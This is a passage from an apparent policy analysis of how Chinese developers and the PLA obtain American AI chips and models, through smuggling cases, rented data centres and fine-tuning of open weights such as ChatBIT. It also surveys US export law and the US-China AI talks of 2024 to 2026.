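The best-documented case involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes the indictment of Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The account that follows is the prosecutors'.

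Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro's staff had to approve each allocation, so the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, then shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants used encrypted messages to agree on quantities and Chinese delivery addresses with brokers.

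It was harder to hide that the servers were gone. Before Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025, the conspirators filled its warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers it had supposedly kept. The team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. In December the Commerce Department planned its own inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas. Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

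Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, but they give no total for the rest of the period. News reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled, though the true figure is presumably somewhere between the two.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

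The scheme began around October 2023, almost four years before anyone will be sentenced, and the servers have been running in China for much of that time. Prosecutors charged the people who moved the servers but none of the Chinese customers who ordered them. Under the compliance test set out earlier, brokers therefore bear the expected penalty for a trade that mostly benefits Chinese developers.

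### The other cases of 2025 and 2026

The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, listed several smaller cases in an April 2026 report. Court records and news reports provide the rest.

| Case | Date of charges or arrests | Route | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | August 2025 | Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars in chips, at least 21 shipments |
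| Janford Realtor, Tampa | November 2025 | Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million in payments from China |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | December 2025 | US warehouses, then China and Hong Kong | At least $160 million in chips, including failed exports |
| Thai front companies | March 2026 | Thailand | $170 million order for 750 servers |
| Keelung, Taiwan | August 2026 | Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 entered China |
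| Earthmade Computer, California | October 2026 | Malaysia and Singapore | Over $300 million in servers |

The owners of Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a deal, sent 400 A100 chips to China, and agents stopped a further shipment of 50 H200s. The quantities are small, but the indictment alleges that the Chinese military wanted such chips to design and test weapons, according to Fortune (2025).

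In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes how others in the network used straw buyers, who claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Agents seized chips worth more than $50 million.

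The Thai attempt failed before any chips moved. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, according to Nvidia, the would-be smugglers had not got past its checks. In February 2025, Singapore police raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three over Dell and Super Micro servers. A shell company named Luxuriate Your Life had posed as the servers' end user.

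*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) puts the diverted chips and servers in four of the American cases at roughly $974 million. That total combines figures that aren't comparable, since the Tampa figure counts payments, the Houston figure includes chips that never left the country, and the Super Micro figure covers only a few weeks in 2025.

Court cases mostly show the sellers, but financing documents that Bloomberg obtained give a rare look at the buyers. According to the summary of them in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, presents itself as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and it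 borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank against the servers and the Moonshot contract. It isn't clear from the documents how the drinks company got the servers.

Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with Lingmeixin. Nvidia and Super Micro denied dealing with the firms involved. Bloomberg could not determine whether anyone had obtained an American licence. After it asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records.

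### How many chips have smugglers moved?

There are only estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of particular deals. The newest estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is hundreds of thousands. Stan reports that figure without saying how it was calculated or what period it covers, but it appears to be a running total. If so, the two estimates may well agree, because smuggling at CNAS's median rate would also bring in hundreds of thousands of chips over a few years.

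The Super Micro case shows why such estimates vary so widely even when investigators have the records. Prosecutors give values in dollars, so an analyst needs a price per chip to convert them into a number of chips. The Thai order works out at about $28,000 a chip, if each server held the usual eight. A data-centre project for ByteDance in Malaysia, described below, works out at about $69,000 a chip, partly because its cost includes more than the chips. The analyst also has to judge how much of what Company-1 bought ended up in China.

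| Value of servers diverted | Chips, at $28,000 each | Chips, at $69,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $510 million | 18,000 | 7,400 |
| $2.5 billion | 89,000 | 36,000 |

The highest estimate is twelve times the lowest, even for one conspiracy that the FBI has investigated in detail. The 2,107 servers in the August audit would have held about 17,000 chips, which suggests that the top left figure is a reasonable minimum. A national estimate also has to allow for smugglers who haven't been caught. The number of prosecutions is a poor guide to how many there are, because cases can rise when smuggling increases or when policing improves.

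Bloomberg estimated that the Qingyang rent was about four and a half times the American rate. Few customers would pay that if smuggled B300s were plentiful in China, so the price is a rough sign that they are not. But such a high premium also rewards smugglers, which is a reason to expect smuggling to continue.

There is also evidence that Chinese developers are using restricted chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. In February a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek was using Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would probably remove the technical signs that it had used them. The Information had earlier put the number of chips at several thousand. These reports don't establish a national total, but even the CNAS median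 would matter a good deal, because American officials thought that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than about 200,000 in 2025, and its best chip was roughly equal to the H100.

### Buying through companies outside China

A Chinese company can get the chips without forging papers if an affiliate buys them in its own name. CBS News found Chinese-owned firms in the United States that bought advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold some of them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale inside the United States isn't an export, so the seller needs no export licence. Licensing becomes an issue only when the chips leave the country, and by then the original seller may no longer be involved.

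The largest known middleman is Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 by Alice Huang. Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). Reporters who visited its Singapore office in October 2025 saw no sign of activity, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

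Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records and found about $13.3 billion in deals for 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, including some $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The total is therefore not the value of the chips Megaspeed bought. The records also show an unusually close relationship with one customer, Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex Enterprise Solutions, which paid billions of dollars in refundable deposits and signed agreements for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity until 2028.

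The New York Times reported in November that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It also reported that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called the reporting "groundless" (Stanciuc, *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, 2026). YTL Power, the Malaysian group behind the data centre, denied helping China obtain the chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and American trade controls (SoyaCincau, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026).

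Whether anyone broke American law in Johor depends on who really bought the chips. If Megaspeed owned them and rented time on them to Alibaba, the arrangement was probably lawful when it began. If Alibaba's deposits paid for the chips and Alibaba decided how to use them, American officials could argue that Megaspeed was a front and that the sale needed a licence from the start. Deposits in the billions make this argument plausible but don't prove it, because data-centre operators often ask large customers to pay in advance. BIS has since put Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies on the Entity List, a step that requires less proof than a prosecution.

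Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. If the report is right, this would be more serious, because Blackwells inside China need a licence, whoever owns them. But a link between Huang and the site doesn't prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer in China can train a model remotely by sending its data and code to a data centre in another country, running the training on rented chips, and downloading the finished weights. Export controls were written for goods that cross borders, but the rented chips stay in the data centre. Distance matters little for training because no user is waiting for an answer.

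Chinese developers can rent chips abroad on a very large scale. According to the House committee, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly used a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani's hardware had previously been worth about $100 million. Alibaba was also reported to be training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. The ByteDance deal was far larger than Janford's 400 A100s or the roughly 256 chips in Qingyang, which suggests that the biggest developers got more chips from renting than most smuggling rings could have supplied. They had good reason to prefer renting, since it was legal and they could get support from the manufacturer.

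The allegations against Moonshot involve both smuggling and renting chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models, and that this broke American export rules. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. BIS was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had obtained American chips illegally, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News.

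Kratsios published no evidence for his claim, and its two parts differ legally. Acquiring the servers without a licence would be a violation. Renting GB300s in Thailand was not obviously illegal in July, unless the operator had obtained them under false pretences or was acting as a front for Moonshot. The Qingyang documents make the alleged acquisition more believable in general, but they can't show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, because Moonshot released K3 in July and signed the Qingyang deal in August.

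Moonshot evidently depends on rented chips. In early November it was reportedly looking for capacity in Europe. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after Washington announced the new rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

### Who could close each route?

Stopping smuggling takes several authorities, because each controls only one leg of the journey. American prosecutors can charge smugglers afterwards if they can arrest them, but the House committee concedes that criminal violations of export controls are extremely hard to prove. BIS can require a licence for the leg that smugglers most often disguise. In a Los Angeles case, the papers for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore looked valid because neither destination needed a licence at the time. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced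 that advanced chips would need a licence for shipment to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Police and customs officers in the transit countries can open crates, and BIS can ask to see the servers after delivery, though the dummies in Company-1's warehouse show that inspectors can be deceived.

Nvidia and the server makers are best placed to stop purchases through fronts because they decide whom to supply, but their record is mixed. Nvidia turned away the Thai buyers but approved Megaspeed in four days, and American officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in its checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Super Micro's compliance team travelled to count servers while one of the company's directors was allegedly helping to deceive the team. The House committee blames weak incentives. The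 law tightly caps civil penalties, so a company may lose less by failing to spot a front company than by refusing a large order. At the end of November, Nvidia promised a new compliance officer who would report to its chief executive and board.

Rented chips are in other countries' data centres, so the United States needs the operators or their governments to turn customers away. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's investment agency is telling operators not to host or serve the seven blacklisted companies. This is advice rather than a ban, although the trade ministry promised to act against anyone who breaks the law. Malaysia has 55 data centres in operation and has approved 117 projects in all. It needs American chips to fill them and has been earning money from Chinese tenants, so its cooperation will probably depend on whether the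 chips or the tenants are easier to replace.

### What could Beijing do?

Every smuggled server has to enter China, where customs officers have powers that no American official has. Rack servers are heavy and bulky, so a few hundred of them are hard to miss if someone is looking. Chinese regulators could also ask the leading laboratories and data centres for invoices and serial numbers, starting in Qingyang, one of the country's national computing hubs. Banks could refuse to lend against servers whose origin the borrower can't explain. To curb remote access, Beijing could order its companies to stop renting restricted chips abroad. All this would be far easier than policing distillation, because data centres are large and fairly few.

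Receiving the chips doesn't break Chinese law just because it breaks American law. Chinese law does punish importers who lie to customs or evade duties, and smugglers who send servers in unmarked boxes may well do both. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports that Moonshot evaded Chinese import controls as well as American export controls, so it may have broken Chinese law too. China wants to limit Nvidia imports, chiefly to create demand for domestic chips, and its slow approvals had already delayed the H200.

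In practice, Chinese authorities seem relaxed about chips already in the country. If Bloomberg's documents are genuine, a Beijing bank accepted B300 servers as security for a loan, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected the state to seize them. Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought smuggling cases, but there is no sign of a Chinese one. Beijing could prosecute importers for breaking Chinese customs rules without recognising American export controls, but this would take computing power away from the laboratories it most wants to succeed.

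## Can anyone stop a downloaded model from being adapted for military use?

Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can intervene the way customs officers can by opening a crate of servers, or a provider can by closing a suspicious account. Anyone with the file can copy it, move it to a network with no internet connection and retrain it there. The developer often won't see the download, because other people host copies. After the download, it has no requests to refuse and no logs to examine.

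Retraining is also cheap. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. If $W$ is one of these, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as $W$. A typical matrix in Meta's Llama 13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the trainer adjusts only about 82,000 numbers, 0.3 per cent of the total.

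A developer can train a model to refuse military questions before releasing it, but further training can change the weights and remove the refusals. The developer also can't leave out military skills, because they aren't separate from civilian ones. For example, summarising a foreign laboratory's research takes the same ability whether the reader is an intelligence officer or a student.

### ChatBIT

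The best-known case was reported in November 2024, when Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The six had fine-tuned an older Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 military dialogue records. The result, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. The researchers hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

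Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2 and date its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. The fullest account of ChatBIT, Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), cites Meta's February 2023 paper and a training set of one trillion tokens, which both fit the first Llama. Meta gave that model only to researchers who applied for it, but someone leaked the weights online within about a week. If ChatBIT was built on the first Llama, even vetting the recipients did not keep it from the PLA.

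Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But those trillions go into building the base model, and Meta had already done that work. For fine-tuning, 100,000 examples is a respectable number, about nine times what the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used in their distillation project. The computing needed is also small. Suppose each record has 500 tokens, which makes 50 million in all. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

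$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{7}) \approx 4 \times 10^{18}$$

A single Nvidia A100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would finish a pass through the data in about nine hours. Chip controls that hold back the training of frontier models can do almost nothing to stop a job this small.

ChatBIT seems to have been weak. Its developers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues would probably score well on such a test whether or not it understood the subject better. In one example, Cheung notes, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. Press accounts also mentioned 90 per cent of GPT-4's ability, but that figure referred to Vicuna and misstated its developers' claim, which was 90 per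 cent of *ChatGPT's* quality with GPT-4 as the judge. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

Other Chinese defence researchers were using Llama 2 at about the same time. A team at the state aircraft maker AVIC used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system made moment-to-moment adjustments. In simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control the simulated forces in training exercises. Both projects were closer to combat than ChatBIT, but they were still research.

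Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and violated its acceptable use policy. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American national security work, although Llama's licence banned military applications, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, treats the change as a sign of how hard it is to hold companies to their own rules on military AI. The change also weakened Meta's case against the PLA, since the company no longer objected to all military use, only to use by militaries it had not authorised.

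### What the PLA has asked for since

The broadest evidence comes from the PLA's purchasing notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to track ships and submarines, fuse data from different sensors, forecast political events and produce deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

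The 9,000 notices cover every kind of AI-related purchase, including vehicles and virtual-reality equipment, and most have nothing to do with adapting a language model. Many were for small sums with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues say the notices show what the PLA wanted, not whether it got anything that worked. Outsiders can't easily check the findings because the notices are no longer online and the report does not cite them individually.

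More recent notices name particular models. Some of the examples in the table come from an April 2026 article by two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The others come from a congressional investigation described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date of notice | Model | Purpose |
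|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network, with local adaptation |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training range in Anhui province |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Infrared and electromagnetic modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing and flight-path analysis |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system |

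All the models have Chinese names, but one is probably a modified American model. By May 2025, DeepSeek had published only one model with 70 billion parameters, which it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from its own R1 model. The laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B", along with 16 export-controlled H100 chips for the research, therefore most likely meant this one. An agreement that barred the PLA from using American models would have to specify whether a model like this counts as American.

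DeepSeek appears in PLA tenders far more often than its rivals. In October 2025, Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. Cheung and Lau, in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), counted dozens of procurement documents that called for DeepSeek over six months. Those documents are still a tiny share of the notices on a platform that carries about 25,000 a day.

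Claims about results deserve more suspicion than the notices do. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Norinco has unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that reportedly runs on DeepSeek and drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour, but the unveiling doesn't show that the vehicle has been deployed.

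Some Chinese military experts also have doubts. Cheung and Lau summarise work from the PLA's artillery and air defence academy, which judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small unmanned platforms and recommended the "more compact" V3, but warned that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 are the same size, 671 billion parameters, so either the summary is inaccurate or the experts hadn't tried to run the models.

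The congressional investigation, published in November 2026, reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading laboratory, several times, most recently in August. The investigators inferred with "moderate confidence" that the military and Zhipu were in regular contact, but did not report what the visitors discussed. They also cited a July notice for a cyber range where DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The Anhui notice of March 2025 uses the same two phrases, so the two notices may concern the same project. According to IANS, the investigators did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

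### Does it still matter whose model it is?

A PLA researcher who wants a strong model to adapt no longer has the good reason to choose Llama that one had in 2024. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that American companies have lost their lead in open models to Chinese ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that Qwen had become the largest model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with over 100,000 derivatives. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American companies offer no open-weight model that can compete with the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

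The PLA would lose very little without American open-weight models, because it could use Chinese models that are at least as good. It would often prefer them, since it would not have to worry about what a foreign developer might have hidden in the weights. The original demand that the PLA stop fine-tuning models like Llama is therefore close to obsolete.

Military fine-tuning of American models could become important again if Washington succeeds in promoting American open-weight models. The committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". If an American company releases the world's best open-weight model, the PLA will be able to download it on the same day as everyone else. Supporters of open weights may well think that winning back customers from Qwen justifies giving the PLA that access.

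For now, American capability is more likely to reach the PLA through distillation. A Chinese laboratory trains its model on answers from Claude or GPT and publishes the weights. A military unit or its contractor then downloads the model and fine-tunes it, much as the ChatBIT team did with Llama. Just Security calls this a "distillation cascade" and cites research suggesting that, once one laboratory publishes its weights and methods, others adopt the extracted abilities and penalties on named companies cannot easily prevent this. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes some military researchers who trained their own systems directly on American models' outputs.

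Nobody knows how much the cascade helps the PLA, for the same reason that nobody knows how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories. McFaul and Bresnick argue that, because the PLA relies on commercial models, slowing China's leading laboratories will also slow its armed forces. That is plausible for offensive cyber work, where a stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one misses. It is less convincing for translation, document writing and summarising intelligence, which make up much of what the PLA has asked for. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, and a delay of that length makes little difference to a translation system. But if the cascade is the main worry, the best place to interrupt it is the start, where American companies still control access to their models.

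### What American law covers

American export controls generally do not apply to published software and technology, meaning material that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Lawyers could argue about whether Llama, with its list of forbidden uses, meets that definition, but BIS has treated open weights as published. In January 2025, under President Biden, it issued the first controls on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations but not open-weight models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule before companies had to comply with it. The administration has since defended open-weight models, and the controls it announced in November 2026 concern chips and access to them.

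The United States also has the Entity List and requires a licence to send certain items to military users in China. Both rules apply only to items that the export regulations cover, so neither prevents a listed organisation from downloading a published file. For example, some of ChatBIT's developers worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which had been on the Entity List since December 2020.

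The same rules have more effect on hardware and services. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the research firm WireScreen and found that chip controls had caused friction and shortages, though the PLA kept acquiring Nvidia chips through a network of 374 companies. In July 2024, one PLA unit tried to rent computing time and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A seller or data centre can refuse such an order. American law also restricts what Americans may do for Chinese military intelligence, so an American engineer who helped one of its units fine-tune Llama could be breaking the law, even though the model is free to download.

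The remaining barrier is the developer's licence, but Cheung calls Llama's military ban a "paper tiger", which seems fair. To enforce it, Meta would have to prove which model a PLA institute had used, show that the institute had accepted the terms, and find a court that could make it stop. A Chinese court is very unlikely to order the country's armed forces to stop, and an American court would have no practical way to enforce such an order. Someone who obtained the weights from a leak may never have agreed to any terms.

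Congress could require a licence before a company publishes its most capable models. The PLA would still have Qwen, DeepSeek and every American model already online.

### What would Beijing have to promise?

The narrowest promise Beijing could make is that the PLA will not use American open-weight models. Beijing would give up little, because Chinese models can do the same work. Under the compliance test, the gain from cheating is now small, so even a weak penalty might deter it. But Washington would gain just as little, and the two governments would argue over how much retraining turns an American model into a Chinese one, as with models like DeepSeek-70B.

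A promise not to use models distilled from American ones would be worth much more to Washington. But if the American accusations are right, it would rule out most of the leading Chinese models, and Beijing would have to accept those accusations before it could apply the rule. No government is likely to deny its armed forces the best domestic technology because of how a private company trained it. The Pentagon, which Trump has ordered to adopt AI faster, would not accept such a rule either.

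Beijing could instead limit what its military does with AI, whatever the model's origin, as in the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Probasco and colleagues think binding commitments on AI systems that support military decisions are unlikely, but see some value in talks about common standards. Such limits might make an accidental war less likely, but they would not keep American technology out of Chinese weapons, the subject of the original complaint.

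Any Chinese curb on military fine-tuning would require Beijing to separate civilian from military AI research, and for years its policy has been to combine them. Its strategy of military-civil fusion encourages the PLA to buy from commercial firms and universities as well as state arms companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations among the winners of 2,857 PLA contracts for AI-related work in 2023 and 2024, an average of fewer than two contracts each. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools. With so many small suppliers, Beijing would have to restrain, and Washington would have to monitor, far more than a few military laboratories.

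Open weights make the separation even harder, because a contractor can adapt DeepSeek for the PLA without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. The State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. That may be true, but a procurement notice that names DeepSeek isn't evidence of it, just as ChatBIT isn't evidence that Meta worked for the PLA.

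Breaches would also be very hard to detect. Inspectors who examine large training runs would miss a job that takes one chip nine hours, and outsiders can't test a military system on a closed network. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its developers published a paper, and about the PLA's interest in DeepSeek because the PLA advertised for suppliers. If Beijing promised to stop adapting models for military use, the easiest way to appear to comply would be to stop publishing such papers and notices.

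## What have the talks on AI produced so far?

Since 2024, talks on AI between the United States and China have produced two statements of principle about weapons, an agreement to keep talking and a planned channel for warnings about AI incidents. China has made no public promise to curb distillation, chip smuggling or military fine-tuning.

These results bind the two governments to very different degrees. An exchange of views commits neither to anything. In a statement, both endorse a principle but set up no way to apply it. A standing channel gives them an agreed way to stay in touch. An obligation is a promise specific enough for outsiders to judge later whether a government kept it. Trump and Xi have agreed on nothing that specific about AI, though they can agree on obligations when they want to. At their Beijing summit in May, China agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm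 products a year until 2028, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

| Meeting | Result on AI | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Each side set out its concerns | Exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Statement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plan for a government dialogue on AI | Standing channel, in outline |
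| Chengdu, July 2026 | American complaint about distillation | Exchange of views |
| New York, September 2026 | Discussion of how to set up the dialogue | Exchange of views |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Standing channels |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions | Statement, on the American account |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

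The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese delegation came from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, with support from the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries responsible for science, industry and planning.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares what the two governments said after their 2024 talks. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including the controls on chips. So chips were already on the agenda, but in the published accounts they were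 a Chinese complaint. The two sides issued no joint statement. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, called the outcomes modest.

That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under "human control", according to the White House. The AI Safety in China newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this result. The agreement covers the final decision but not how much AI may do beforehand, such as warning of an attack or proposing targets. According to the newsletter, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants more detailed rules.

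For the next two years the governments held no formal talks on AI risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the Geneva channel lapsed mainly because both sides staffed it with generalists who lacked technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. The change of president in January 2025 may be enough to explain the lapse. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about safety talks at first and more concerned with chips.

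### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea of a government dialogue on AI in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, but at first only China announced it officially. The White House's account covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, aircraft, beef and poultry, but doesn't mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the presidents had agreed to launch the dialogue, but he gave no agenda. As summarised in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), an earlier briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi dealt mostly with Taiwan, trade and the wars in Iran and Ukraine.

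American officials confirmed the plan in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing. Bessent was keener, and wanted a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Both governments face a threat from such groups, but the three American complaints are about Chinese companies, universities and soldiers, so they fit awkwardly into a dialogue with this purpose.

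Chinese specialists also wanted a narrow agenda. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, proposed that the two countries compare safety-testing methods, run joint or parallel exercises, agree on terminology and set up communication about AI incidents. The governments took up something close to her last suggestion four months later.

### Chengdu, July 2026

American officials raised one of the three complaints with Chinese regulators in person at meetings in Chengdu in July, the only time they are known to have done so. According to the Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, Commerce Department officials complained that Chinese developers were collecting output from leading American models, and warned that some of this could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no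 concrete commitments.

Three people familiar with the discussions described the American complaint to Reuters, but only one source, a US official, described the Chinese reply. Reuters published the story on 17 November, four months after the exchange and two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to requests for comment. Reuters didn't name the Chinese regulators involved, but its request to the Cyberspace Administration suggests that the agency may have taken part.

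The Americans may have been in Chengdu for a meeting of digital and AI ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group on 23 July, but Reuters doesn't make that connection. In Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026), the Chinese minister who chaired it talked about computing infrastructure and help for small businesses. If the Americans raised their complaint around the APEC meeting, they presumably did so in a side meeting.

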